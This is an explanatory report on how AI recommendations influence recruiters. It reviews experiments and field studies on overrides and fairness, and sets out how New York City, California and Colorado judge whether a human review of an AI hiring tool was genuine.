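Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the results on time and effort. He also points out that, besides giving different percentages, the instructions described the 85% tool as performing "very well" with "a few" mistakes and the 75% tool as performing "well" with "some" mistakes, so the wording may have mattered more than the numbers. Recruiters can't have learned much about the difference from the practice rounds, because they saw the tool's advice on only eight applications, where the better tool would make one mistake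 on average and the weaker tool two.

Recruiters would sometimes agree with the tools even without seeing their advice. Someone who is right 72% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, would agree with the 85%-accurate tool on about 66% of applications. The actual rate was 74%, which is what we would expect if recruiters deferred to the tool on roughly a quarter of applications and ignored it on the rest. For the 75%-accurate tool, the baseline is 61%, which is higher than the actual 53%, so some recruiters may have reacted against its advice. These baselines are rough because people and tools often misjudge the same applicants.

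### Why the results differ

How much the AI influenced reviewers in these experiments probably depended largely on what other grounds they had for choosing. Its influence was 71 to 81 points when the candidates were equally good and the AI recommended only one group. It was a little over 20 points when French recruiters compared a better CV with a worse one, and my rough estimate for the 85% tool is similar.

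The experiments also differed in their participants and tasks, so how closely matched the candidates were can't be the whole explanation. But it makes sense that people rely on a recommendation most when the applications don't make one candidate clearly better.

If so, the recruiter with 1,000 applicants is easiest to influence around the cut-off. The applicants ranked 45th and 55th may be almost equally good, and a small bias in the tool could decide which of them gets an interview. She would more easily recognise an excellent applicant the tool had ranked 700th, but only if she opened the file.

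The findings on trust and effort are compatible too. A recruiter can trust human experts more in general and still follow software when comparing two similar CVs. She can also work harder when she knows that a tool is often wrong. Dell'Acqua gave his recruiters an accuracy figure, but the French recruiters had none.

Reviewers with strong preferences of their own may defer less to AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who deferred less than the participants in the American experiment but were equally likely to follow a discriminatory AI and one designed to be fair. An early account of the project by the European Commission (2024) said that the professionals "largely ignored AI advice". The advice still had some effect, since the European Commission (2025) later reported that the fair AI reduced gender bias without eliminating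 it.

Evidence from real recruitment is more encouraging. In their study of 58,765 jobs at the Danish portal Jobindex, Kaya and Bogers found that recruiters working without AI produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's, and that more deliberation was associated with fairer results. The recruiters couldn't see candidates' names, photos or genders, so they weren't consciously correcting the gender balance. They were also sourcing candidates, not approving rejections. The study doesn't measure how much AI recommendations influence recruiters, because it didn't vary the recommendation for the same candidate, but it shows that recruiters don't necessarily reproduce a tool's imbalance.

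### What AI settles before the sign-off

All of these experiments begin when the reviewer sees a candidate. By then, AI may already have helped decide what counts as a good candidate.

Suppose an AI system drafts the advert for a warehouse manager and lists a university degree as essential, although the job doesn't need one. The screening tool rejects an experienced applicant without a degree, and the recruiter agrees after reading the application carefully. If the tool had recommended the applicant, the recruiter would have overridden it because the advert requires a degree. The tool's recommendation doesn't influence her decision, but the requirement the AI wrote determines it. To detect this, the employer would have to give some recruiters the AI's criteria and others the hiring manager's, then compare their choices.

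Surati and colleagues interviewed 22 American recruiters, who described several ways this can happen. The recruitment director whose team missed the stray rubric item also used AI to transcribe the team's conversation with the hiring manager and pick out themes for the questions and rubric. He said the team didn't have to do much beyond that, and that they didn't use AI to make any "real decisions in hiring". Another director used a tool that looked for patterns among people the company had already talked to and used them to build an ideal profile, a job description and an interview plan.

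AI also selected the evidence. One recruiter told a bot which parts of an interview to summarise, such as a candidate's experience with large clients, and put the result into the candidate's scorecard. A hiring manager who reads only the scorecard can't notice an answer the summary left out. Surati and colleagues call AI an "invisible architect" because it shapes the criteria and the information while recruiters think it does low-level work.

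Most of the recruiters were nevertheless sure that they were in control. One said, "I'm the deciding factor, right?" That may accurately describe who makes the choice, but it is poor evidence of how much the AI influences it. Ben could truthfully say that he approved all 100 decisions and still not know that he would have made 60 of them differently if the AI had recommended otherwise.

The interviews have other limits. The researchers contacted 560 people on LinkedIn, of whom 19 took part, and found the other three through personal contacts and referrals. The recruiters described past work from memory, and three withheld details because of company policy. They also had a reason to present themselves as careful, so their admissions of not checking AI output are more believable than their claims of control. The interviews don't show how common these practices are, or whether the AI-written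 rubrics were worse than the ones recruiters would have written.

### Loss of skill

Recruiters who rely on AI may also become worse at judging its output. One recruiter told Surati and colleagues that she would know much more if someone trained her in the technologies she recruited for. Instead, she used AI to write her screening questions and felt that she was "just reading from a prompter". A junior recruiter was trying to depend less on ChatGPT in case she lost access to it. A chief executive no longer wanted to read CVs manually and compared doing so to reading a book.

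Some recruiters had also learned from AI. One could now write a spreadsheet formula that ChatGPT had taught her, and the recruiter who worried about reading from a prompter also used AI to explain unfamiliar technologies in plain language. But knowing more about a technology doesn't necessarily mean a recruiter can assess a candidate without help.

The recruiters' distrust of AI didn't always lead to better checking either. Because applicants also use AI, some recruiters had become suspicious of CVs that matched the advert too well, and relied more on gut instinct and cultural fit. A recruiter who rejects a tool's top candidate for these reasons is acting independently, but she may be replacing the tool's bias with her own.

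These accounts make a loss of skill plausible, but Surati and colleagues didn't test anyone's ability before and after using AI. Dell'Acqua measured accuracy, but the task lasted about an hour, which is too short to show whether skills fade. An employer could find out more by asking its recruiters to assess a few applications without the tool, once before introducing it and then every few months.

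## Do human overrides improve hiring decisions?

When a recruiter overrides an AI tool, she will sometimes reverse a recommendation that was right. Her overrides improve hiring decisions only if she corrects more mistakes than she introduces.

### The arithmetic of overrides

Suppose the tool is right about 800 of the 1,000 applicants and wrong about 200. The recruiter corrects 30% of its errors (60 applicants) but also reverses 5% of its correct outputs (40 applicants). Accuracy rises from 80% to 82%. If she corrects only 20% of the errors, she fixes 40 decisions but still reverses 40 correct ones, so accuracy stays at 80%.

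For the general condition, call the tool's accuracy A, the share of its errors that she fixes F, and the share of its correct outputs that she spoils S:

Final accuracy = A(1 − S) + (1 − A)F

This is higher than A only if (1 − A)F is greater than AS, which means F/S must be greater than A/(1 − A). She has to be more than four times as likely to reverse a wrong output as a right one if the tool is 80% accurate, and more than 19 times as likely if it is 95% accurate. The table applies this to a recruiter who reverses 5% of correct outputs.

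| Tool's accuracy | Share of errors she must fix to break even |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.5% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 45% |
| 95% | 95% |
| 98% | Impossible |

In other words, her overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right. A recruiter who would be less accurate than the tool on her own can therefore still improve on it, as long as she overrides it only when she has information it lacks. Reversing a random 10% of the 80% accurate tool's outputs would lower accuracy to 74%.

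The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment didn't meet this condition. Those with the 85% accurate tool did roughly 11 points worse than if they had always followed it, and those with the 75% accurate tool did only as well as if they had.

The condition treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they often aren't. If the recruiter reinstates four rejected applicants and only one is suitable, she has made the decisions less accurate. But if missing a good applicant harms the employer more than three wasted interviews, her overrides were still worthwhile, at least before counting her time.

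### Why employers can't just check

An employer can't easily put its own numbers into the formula, because it doesn't know which of the tool's outputs were errors. It finds out how people perform only if it hires them. When a recruiter rejects someone the tool recommended, nobody learns whether that person would have done well. When a recruiter overrides a rejection and the new hire does well, the employer still doesn't know whether the applicant who lost the place would have done better.

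The performance of the people who get hired can be misleading too. Suppose a manager hires low scorers only when they impress her in person. These hires might do as well as the high scorers, which would make the tool look useless, even though the low scorers she turned down would have done much worse.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a good hire. Length of stay is easy to measure, but a good worker may leave early for a better job and a poor one may stay for years. Passing an interview shows that an interviewer liked the candidate, so a tool that predicts interview results may only have learned what interviewers like.

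### Managers who overruled a test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) dealt with the missing outcomes by comparing managers with one another. They studied 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and likely behaviour at work, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they preferred. After the firms introduced the test, 445 managers made about 91,000 hires.

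Hoffman and colleagues estimate that the test made new hires stay about 25% longer. They could estimate this because the firms introduced the test in different places at different times. Longer stays matter in this job because the median worker leaves after 99 days and spends the first several weeks in paid training.

They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. Because applicant groups differed, they divided this count by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made. The average exception rate was 22%.

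A manager may make an exception for a good reason, such as an impressive interview, or a bad one, such as a shared hobby. In the paper's model, managers get a noisy private signal of an applicant's quality, but they care partly about quality and partly about something of no use to the firm. They make more exceptions when they have better private information, which improves their hires, or when they are more biased, which makes their hires worse. If the managers who make the most exceptions get the worst hires, they can't all be acting on superior information.

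When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points), their new hires stayed 6% to 7% less time than those of other managers at the same location. The pattern also appeared between locations. The test made new hires stay about 26% longer where the exception rate was average, but only about 9% longer where it was one standard deviation higher.

The data didn't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green applicant had declined an offer would wrongly appear to have made an exception. To reduce this problem, Hoffman and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases with at least as many green applicants as hires, and the result held.

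They could also observe some of the applicants managers had passed over, because managers sometimes hired them in a later month. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer than that yellow, though this estimate is imprecise. When a manager had chosen a red first, passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the red, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. This is only a partial solution, since the applicants who eventually got a job may have been better than those who never did.

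Hoffman and colleagues found no evidence that exceptions raised output per hour, using data on 62,427 workers at six of the firms. The results therefore don't support the explanation that managers were accepting shorter stays in return for faster workers.

The study did not randomly assign managers to follow the test or ignore it, so some unmeasured difference between them could explain part of the result. It also does not show that every exception was a mistake. A manager who made a few well-chosen exceptions may have done better than the test alone, even though managers who made many did worse.

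### Interviewing the people whom screeners rejected

The most direct way to find out how rejected applicants would have done is to interview some of them anyway. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, did this at a large company hiring software engineers. The company had trained an algorithm on four years of past applications to predict who would get an offer. The algorithm scored about 40,000 new applicants and approved the roughly 800 with at least a 10% predicted chance of an offer. Half of these, chosen at random, automatically got an interview. The other half went through the usual human screeners, who didn't know the algorithm's predictions. The interviewers didn't know about the experiment.

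Of the applicants the algorithm had approved and left to the screeners, the screeners chose to interview about half and rejected about 30%, while roughly a fifth withdrew. Similar applicants in the other group got interviews automatically, so Cowgill could work out the rejected applicants' pass rate by comparing the two groups. With 400 applicants in each group, for example, the automatic interviews would add about 120 interviews. If these produced about 44 extra offers, the applicants whom screeners would have rejected must have passed about 37% of the time, which is the rate Cowgill found.

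Cowgill reports that they were 14% more likely to pass than applicants whom both the algorithm and the screeners chose. Those who were hired also added and deleted more lines of code than the screeners' picks. Lines of code are a crude measure of a programmer's work, but they don't depend on whether an interviewer liked the person.

The screeners judged candidates without seeing the algorithm's choices, so their rejections weren't overrides. The rejections do show what would have happened if the company had let screeners veto those choices without knowing what they were. In the group with automatic interviews, Cowgill told screeners that the algorithm had suggested the candidate and then asked whether they agreed. They agreed on about 85% of the candidates who hadn't withdrawn, compared with 60% when they didn't know the algorithm's choice. So seeing the recommendation removed most of the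 disagreement, including, presumably, many bad rejections.

The screeners also rated these candidates from 1 to 5. Their ratings helped predict who would pass the interview, but added nothing once Cowgill accounted for the algorithm's score. This makes sense, since both were based on the same CVs.

The paper is an unfinished draft with placeholders for some comparisons, so its exact figures call for some caution. A bigger limitation for the recruiter with 1,000 applicants is that the random draw included only people the algorithm had approved. The experiment therefore shows that screeners were bad at choosing which of the algorithm's picks to reject, but not whether they could have found good candidates among the roughly 39,000 people it didn't approve. Sign-off on rejections is supposed to lead to overrides in favor of those candidates.

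### Hiring with AI compared with hiring without it

Other field experiments compare recruiters who have AI help with recruiters who don't. If the recruiters with AI do better, that is a reason to use the AI, but not necessarily to keep the human sign-off, because the AI might have done as well or better alone.

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments at micro1, a recruitment platform with which two of the four authors were affiliated. In one, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed an interview with an AI system. For half of the applicants, recruiters chose finalists using only the CV and a keyword-based score. For the other half, they also used a report on the AI interview. A hiring manager then interviewed the finalists without knowing which group they came from. About 46% passed when the recruiters had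 seen the report, and 29% when they hadn't. The difference has a standard error of 8.5 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 1 to 34 points.

The other experiment added the AI interview to a live hiring process with 34,493 applicants for one job. The pass rate was 20 percentage points higher for finalists from the AI-assisted group, but each group had only 35 finalists, and the unadjusted difference could be due to chance. Three-quarters of the applicants invited to the AI interview didn't complete it, so the two groups of recruiters were effectively choosing from different people.

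The blind interviews compared both groups of finalists fairly, but Aka and colleagues didn't measure how anyone performed at work. They also had no group in which the AI alone picked the finalists. In the first experiment, recruiters who saw the report chose people with weaker CV scores and stronger AI ratings. The improvement may therefore have come mostly from following the AI rather than from the recruiters' own judgement.

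Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested a different division of work, in which AI conducts the interview and a person makes the decision. Their experiment covered 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. It randomly assigned eligible applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In every case, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the results of a standard test, then decided whether to make an offer.

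Recruiters offered jobs to 9.73% of applicants in the AI group and 8.70% of those in the human group. To check whether recruiters were simply more lenient towards people they hadn't interviewed themselves, Jabarian and Henkel also looked at what happened afterwards. They counted everyone they had assigned to each group, including those who never got an offer. Applicants in the AI group were 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay in it for at least a month. Among those who accepted an offer, the AI group was also 6% more likely to still be employed after a month, which suggests that recruiters hadn't lowered their standards. Jabarian and Henkel's 2026 revision adds that the people hired were no less productive.

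The voice agent made no recommendations, so the recruiters had nothing to override. When AI had conducted the interview, they gave less weight to it and more to the language test, but the experiment can't show whether this improved their decisions. The results also come from one provider, one labour market and one type of job, as the review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) notes.

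### When overrides are likely to help

The main argument for overrides is that people know things that aren't in the data. A recruiter might know that a local factory closed last month, which explains why an applicant left a job after six weeks. She might recognise a foreign qualification that rarely appears in the tool's data. These cases may be rare, but she doesn't need to override often to be useful.

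Some evidence from skilled work supports the value of human judgment. Hoffman and colleagues cite research in which managers' discretion over performance was valuable in a high-skilled service profession, and other research in which reviewers of scientific proposals noticed signs of quality that CVs and metrics missed. They warn that their own findings may not apply to complex jobs or to work in teams.

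The argument against overrides is that people are inconsistent as well as biased. In Cowgill's model, a recruiter's choice depends on the candidates' chances of passing, a fixed preference for one type of candidate, and a random element that could come from things like the weather or a football result. This random element would lead even an unprejudiced recruiter to make some bad overrides. These overrides do more harm when the tool is more accurate, because more of the decisions the recruiter reverses were right.

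The case against routine overrides is strongest when the tool is good at predicting something the employer can measure and the reviewer knows little beyond what is in the same CV, as in Cowgill's experiment. But extra information doesn't always make overrides worthwhile. The managers Hoffman and colleagues studied could draw on interviews and CVs, while the test scored only a questionnaire, yet those who made more exceptions got worse hires. They didn't usually supervise the people they hired, so they had little opportunity to learn from their mistakes. Overrides look more promising when the tool is weak, the job is unusual, or the reviewer can point to a specific fact the tool lacked. A manager who has worked with previous hires may also know which kinds of high scorer tend to disappoint. But none of these field studies measures such overrides separately, so the case for them rests more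 on reasoning than on evidence.

An employer could test its own overrides without interviewing hundreds of rejected applicants. Cowgill points out that cases where the person and the algorithm agree don't help to show which is better. If a recruiter and the tool disagree about 40 applicants, the employer could interview 20 of them, chosen at random, without telling the interviewers whether the recruiter or the tool favoured each applicant. The recruiter's overrides are probably helping if her picks pass more often than the tool's. Twenty interviews are too few to be conclusive, but a large employer could combine the results from many vacancies.

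Employers could also cap the number of overrides. Hoffman and colleagues mention later theoretical work showing that such a cap is sometimes the best policy. A cap would encourage a manager to save her overrides for the cases she feels surest about, though this helps only if she is more often right when she feels sure.

### Do accuracy and fairness go together?

In Cowgill's experiment, the algorithm selected more women, more people from racial minorities and more graduates of less prestigious universities than the screeners did, and the gains in quality came from these non-traditional candidates. The algorithm had learned from the company's past decisions, but Cowgill argues that it could still favor these candidates because the screeners had been inconsistent as well as biased, and had therefore given some of them a chance.

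Suppose that 60% of graduates from little-known universities would pass the interview, compared with 30% from famous ones, but that recruiters prefer the famous ones. For each interview, a recruiter chooses between one candidate of each type, and the training data record only who got an offer. If recruiters pick the little-known graduate 40% of the time, then 100 choices produce 24 offers to little-known graduates and 18 to famous ones. The algorithm learns to prefer the little-known graduates, which corrects the recruiters' bias. If they pick the little-known graduate only 20% of the time, the figures are 12 and 24. The algorithm then learns to choose the famous one every time, which is worse than the recruiters' own choices.

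An employer that replaces inconsistent people with a consistent tool may therefore lose the variety in decisions that it needs to find the tool's mistakes. The same would happen if reviewers stayed but approved everything. Interviewing some applicants at random would restore that variety, and would probably be more informative than relying on recruiters' inconsistency.

Kaya and Bogers used data from the Danish portal Jobindex to measure gender balance in ordinary recruitment. Their parity ratio is a woman's chance of being selected divided by a man's, so a ratio below 1 means that women are underrepresented.

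| How candidates were selected | Parity ratio |
|---|---|
| AI's top suggestions, with no human choice | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the AI's list first | 0.85 |
| Their choices from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| Their choices from later searches | 0.88 |

Recruiters and AI together had a better ratio (0.85) than recruiters alone (0.81) or the AI alone, but recruiters chose which jobs to use the AI's list for, and that choice could explain much of the 0.04 gap between them and recruiters alone. The AI's top suggestions had a ratio of 0.71 for those jobs and 0.70 for all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 for the jobs where recruiters skipped the list. The two sets of jobs therefore differed by about 0.03 before recruiters did anything.

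The increase from 0.71 to 0.79 when recruiters chose from the AI's list is better evidence that human review helped, because it compares choices for the same jobs. But the ratio compares selected candidates with everyone in the CV database, so a month with many vacancies for electricians could lower it even if every recruiter was fair. The mix of vacancies can't be the full explanation, though, because women were underrepresented among the contacted candidates in about 85% of job categories when Kaya and Bogers compared them only with others in the same category.

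Jobindex usually doesn't find out who gets hired, so Kaya and Bogers used candidates' replies as a rough measure of how well recruiters had matched them to jobs. Lists with a better gender balance got slightly more positive replies, but the correlation was only 0.07. Fairness didn't seem to reduce accuracy, but it hardly improved accuracy either. About 71% of candidates never replied, and those interested in a job won't necessarily be good at it.

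AI can make reviewers' judgements more or less fair, depending on the information it gives them. Avery and colleagues (2024) found that showing evaluators applicants' AI scores closed a gender gap in their assessments that had disadvantaged women. But Wilson and colleagues found that biased recommendations can make reviewers' judgements less fair. Employers also need to check more than overall figures. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes an audit of about 497,000 records from a public employment service, in which overall parity hid disparities by age, salary and combinations of characteristics.

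Accuracy and fairness are most likely to seem in conflict when the measure of a good hire is biased. If interviewers mark women down, a tool that has learned from their marks will also score women too low, but will look accurate when the employer checks it against those marks. A recruiter who rightly overrides the tool's rejection of a woman will then appear to have made a mistake when the interviewers fail her. To find out that the recruiter was right, the employer would have to hire some of these women and measure their work independently of the interviewers' opinions.

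## How do US states decide whether a human review was real?

American rules on AI in hiring mostly use human review to decide whether a tool is covered at all, and rarely require a person to approve the result. An employer with a genuine reviewer may therefore not owe applicants a notice, an explanation or an appeal. Whether a review counts as genuine depended, under New York City's law, on how much weight the AI's score carried. In California it depends on what the reviewer does, and in Colorado on whether the score affected the outcome.

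### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. The law required employers that used an "automated employment decision tool" to commission a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the tool in advance.

The law covered a tool only if the employer used its output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's rules defined that phrase narrowly, requiring that the output be the only factor, count for more than any other factor, or be used to overrule a conclusion that someone had reached on other grounds.

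Suppose an employer ranks 1,000 applicants by a total score, with 30% coming from an AI tool and 35% from each of two criteria judged by people. The AI's score could easily decide who makes the top 50, but the law wouldn't cover the tool because both of the other criteria carry more weight. An employer could also reason that its tool was exempt because its recruiter had discretion and treated the score as one consideration among several. Outsiders couldn't check this, because an employer that considered its tool exempt had nothing to publish.

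In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The researchers couldn't say that the rest were breaking the law, since some may have had no such tool and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. Nearly all of the published audits put the tool above four-fifths, the ratio below which American regulators see a rough warning sign of discrimination. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that they were exempt and published no audit.

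Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, an audit of the city department responsible for the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The department relied on complaints and had received two in about two years. That isn't surprising, because applicants who don't know that a tool scored them have no reason to complain about it.

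### California: did the technology replace the person?

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027. They cover hiring, but only where technology substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make the decision without human involvement. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a reviewer's involvement counts only if she meets three conditions:

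- She knows how to interpret and use the output.
- She reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information.
- She has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

This is a better test than New York's, because an employer can't pass it just by giving someone the authority to disagree. A recruiter who clicks "confirm" after ten seconds has that authority but hasn't analysed anything. The meaning of "other relevant information" is still open to argument. A CV must surely count, but it is less clear whether reading only an AI's summary of the CV is enough.

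The test also doesn't measure how much the output sways a reviewer who reads the file. Ben, the invented recruiter who would have made 60 of his 100 decisions differently if the tool had recommended otherwise, could meet all three conditions if he understands the scores, reads every application and is free to reject the tool's advice. His employer's tool would then fall outside the regulations, even though it determined most of his choices.

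The regulations often don't cover smaller employers. They apply only to businesses already covered by the state's privacy law, such as those with annual revenue above roughly $28 million or those that process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households.

An employer whose tool is covered must notify people before using it and, on request, explain how the tool processed their information and what it produced. The employer must also generally let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a person who can overturn the result. But Zweifel-Keegan points out an important exception for hiring. The employer needn't offer either option if it uses the tool solely to assess someone's ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

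An employer in California can reject applicants automatically and give them no appeal if the tool works. But it is hard to show that the tool works, because the employer never sees how the rejected applicants would have performed.

California's civil rights rules, in force since October 2025, are separate from the privacy regulations and much broader. According to the law firm Seyfarth, they cover any computational process that makes an employment decision or "facilitates human decision making" about one. If a recruiter carefully reads all 1,000 files, the privacy regulations may not apply to the tool, but her employer is still liable under the civil rights rules if the tool leads to discrimination.

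Another California law, SB 947, signed in September 2026, covers the discipline and dismissal of existing employees and requires a human reviewer to corroborate the AI's output. A similar bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2025, SB 7, gave examples of what a reviewer might use, including managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and interviews with witnesses. An employer has almost none of this for an applicant. At the screening stage, the reviewer often has only the tool's output and the CV it was based on, so she can check whether the tool misread the CV but can't corroborate much else.

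### Colorado: did the score affect the outcome?

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers a tool if its output "materially influences" an important decision about someone, such as whether to hire them. That means the output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people or by narrowing the options.

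The act can therefore cover a tool even if a person makes every decision. Unlike California's regulations, it has no minimum employer size, and it also applies to non-profit organisations.

The act has gaps, some of them at the stages where recruiters in the study by Surati and colleagues were least likely to notice AI's effect. It applies to technology that processes personal data to produce an output about an individual. If AI drafts a job advert and adds an unnecessary degree requirement, it processes nobody's data, so the act probably doesn't cover the drafting. The act also exempts AI that only summarises or organises information for a human reviewer, as long as the system produces no score, recommendation or similar inference that materially influences the decision. An interview summary that leaves out a candidate's best answer could qualify for this exemption. "Search" is exempt too,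 and vendors of sourcing tools may well argue that this includes searching a CV database for candidates.

### The presumption, and how to rebut it

A hiring log can't show whether a score changed a recruiter's mind, so the act lets the attorney general write presumptions, which determine who has to prove what. Three versions of the main presumption appeared in 2026.

Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) describes the August draft. That draft presumed that an AI system's output had materially influenced a decision if, among other things, the output set a threshold or constrained the options. The October draft presumed material influence if the decision maker had reviewed an output about the person and the decision was consistent with that output.

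The attorney general adopted the final version on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. The presumption now applies if the tool produces a score, rank, classification or recommendation about a person and the employer reviews it "before or during the decision-making process". So if the recruiter saw the score, the employer has to show that it didn't materially influence her.

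To show that a human review was real, the employer needs evidence about the person who made the decision. It can show that she independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI system's output, and that she had the reasonably necessary time, the authority, and enough knowledge of the subject to do so. Evidence that the employer made a decision inconsistent with the output also counts.

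The rules include a hiring example in which a manager reviews candidates' work samples, interviews them, and looks at their AI scores. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the scores while deciding, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. The employer can't rebut it if the manager simply picks whoever the tool ranked first and checks no other evidence.

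Time is the easiest of these kinds of evidence to check. If a recruiter spent six seconds on each application, the employer's own software will show it. Staney observes that employers bought these tools to make recruiters faster, and that this speed now counts as evidence against the employers. A review that took half a minute is harder to judge. The professional recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment took about 20 seconds per application without any tool. They were judging only one skill, but an employer could still argue that half a minute is a normal time to spend on a CV.

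A more basic problem is that this evidence shows how the recruiter worked but not how the score affected her decisions. Ben's records could show the same files opened, time spent and authority to disagree as those of Ana, who agreed with the tool just as often but ignored its advice. His employer could therefore probably rebut the presumption, even though the score affected the outcome for most of his applicants. Telling the two recruiters apart would require a test with reversed recommendations.

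It makes sense to count a decision that departs from the tool's output as evidence about that applicant's review. But if it also helps to rebut the presumption for other applicants, employers have a reason to make sure recruiters override the tool occasionally. Reversing a few results at random would then improve an employer's legal position but make its hiring worse.

Hiding the score until the recruiter has recorded her decision would be more useful. Under the quoted wording, the presumption shouldn't then arise, because she wouldn't have seen the score before or during the decision. But this works only if she reads every application. If the tool chooses which 50 files she opens, it has already affected the result for the other 950, even if she never sees a score.

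An employer also couldn't escape the act by making sure nobody looks at the scores. The presumption might not apply to a rejection the software sends by itself, but the attorney general wouldn't need it, because an output that decides the outcome alone clearly meets the act's definition of material influence.

### Human review after a rejection

If the tool is covered, the employer must give notice before using it, and can do so with a prominent public notice such as a link near the application form. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, the employer must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language, and explain the applicant's rights and how to get more information. Staney reports that the employer has 15 days to answer a request for more information.

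The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* gave an example in which an employer tells an unsuccessful candidate that it used an automated score and gave it the same weight as the scores from the employees who interviewed them. New York City's rules would have exempted the same tool because its score didn't count for more than the others. The August draft also required employers to disclose a score if it was one of the principal reasons for the decision, and ruled out vague explanations such as "internal standards".

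An applicant can ask the employer to correct inaccurate personal data, such as a wrong employment date, but the act gives no right to have a score or prediction corrected. An applicant who thinks a score was unfair has to ask for a human review instead.

This later review has its own legal definition. The reviewer must be trained to review the decision and have the authority to approve, change or override it. She must consider the available relevant primary evidence, which in hiring would presumably include the application itself, and must not default to the tool's output. She also needs enough information to understand the output's purpose and limitations, and which kinds of data and main factors produced it.

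According to Staney, the employer must confirm a request for review within 10 days and complete the review within 45, and AI "may not assist" in it. The ban on AI is strict for employers whose recruiters now read most applications through AI summaries, but it makes the review more independent than most sign-offs because the reviewer at least has to start from the application.

But the review may come too late to get the applicant the job. If the employer takes the full 30 days to send its explanation and the applicant replies at once, the review could finish 75 days after the rejection. The act provides for "reconsideration" of the decision but doesn't require the employer to keep the post open. An applicant who wins might get an interview for the next vacancy, or only an admission that the first decision was wrong.

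The employer also has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act doesn't define. The August draft included a presumption about commercial reasonableness that depended on whether a decision concerned a "basic human need". SIFMA (2026), the trade association for the American securities industry, wanted that term limited to food, shelter, clothing and medical care, which doesn't include work.

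How regulators and courts treat large numbers of rejections matters a lot to applicants. An employer that has rejected 9,900 people for 100 places can argue more convincingly than a small firm that reviewing them all again would be unreasonable, but it is also more likely to have rejected them without anyone reading their applications.

### Objections from both sides

Business groups objected to the presumption, the disclosures and the timetable. Crenshaw (2026) stated these objections most fully in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce about the October draft. Crenshaw argued that the rule confused correlation with causation by presuming that a tool had influenced any decision that matched its output. The presumption would apply even if a trained reviewer independently reached the same conclusion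 as an accurate tool. Crenshaw argued that the rule would therefore penalise accuracy and give employers less reason to pay for human review.

Crenshaw is right that agreement doesn't prove influence, as Ana's case shows. But the employer can rebut a presumption, and it holds nearly all the evidence about how its recruiters work. Without a presumption, the attorney general would have to prove what a recruiter was thinking. The adopted text, as Staney quotes it, no longer depends on whether the decision matched the tool's output. This removes the odd penalty for agreeing with an accurate tool, but only by extending the presumption to decisions that went against the tool, which the Chamber can't have intended.

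The Chamber also wanted the state to confirm that fixed rules set by people, such as an automatic cut-off on eligibility, aren't covered. This is reasonable for a question about work permits, where the software only applies the rule. But exempting a fixed cut-off on an AI's score would be a serious loophole, because even when a person chooses the rule "reject everyone below 0.8", the model's scores determine who is rejected.

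The act requires a trained reviewer who has the authority to override the decision, considers primary evidence, does not default to the system's output, and has enough information to understand that output. Crenshaw argued that the draft went beyond the act on the later review, but described the act as requiring only training and the authority to override.

The complaint about time is stronger. AFSA (2026), which represents consumer lenders, warned in September that businesses might have two months or less to find qualified reviewers, train them, give them access to the evidence and set up records. They ended up with 43 days between the adoption of the rules and 1 January. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups raised the same concern at the public hearing on 26 October, along with possible conflicts with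 existing laws. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months. But employers have known the act's definition of human review since May, so they could have started on training and records before the details were settled.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in urging the state to strengthen the rules. EPIC's counsel Kara Williams testified at the same hearing.

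### The xAI lawsuit and enforcement

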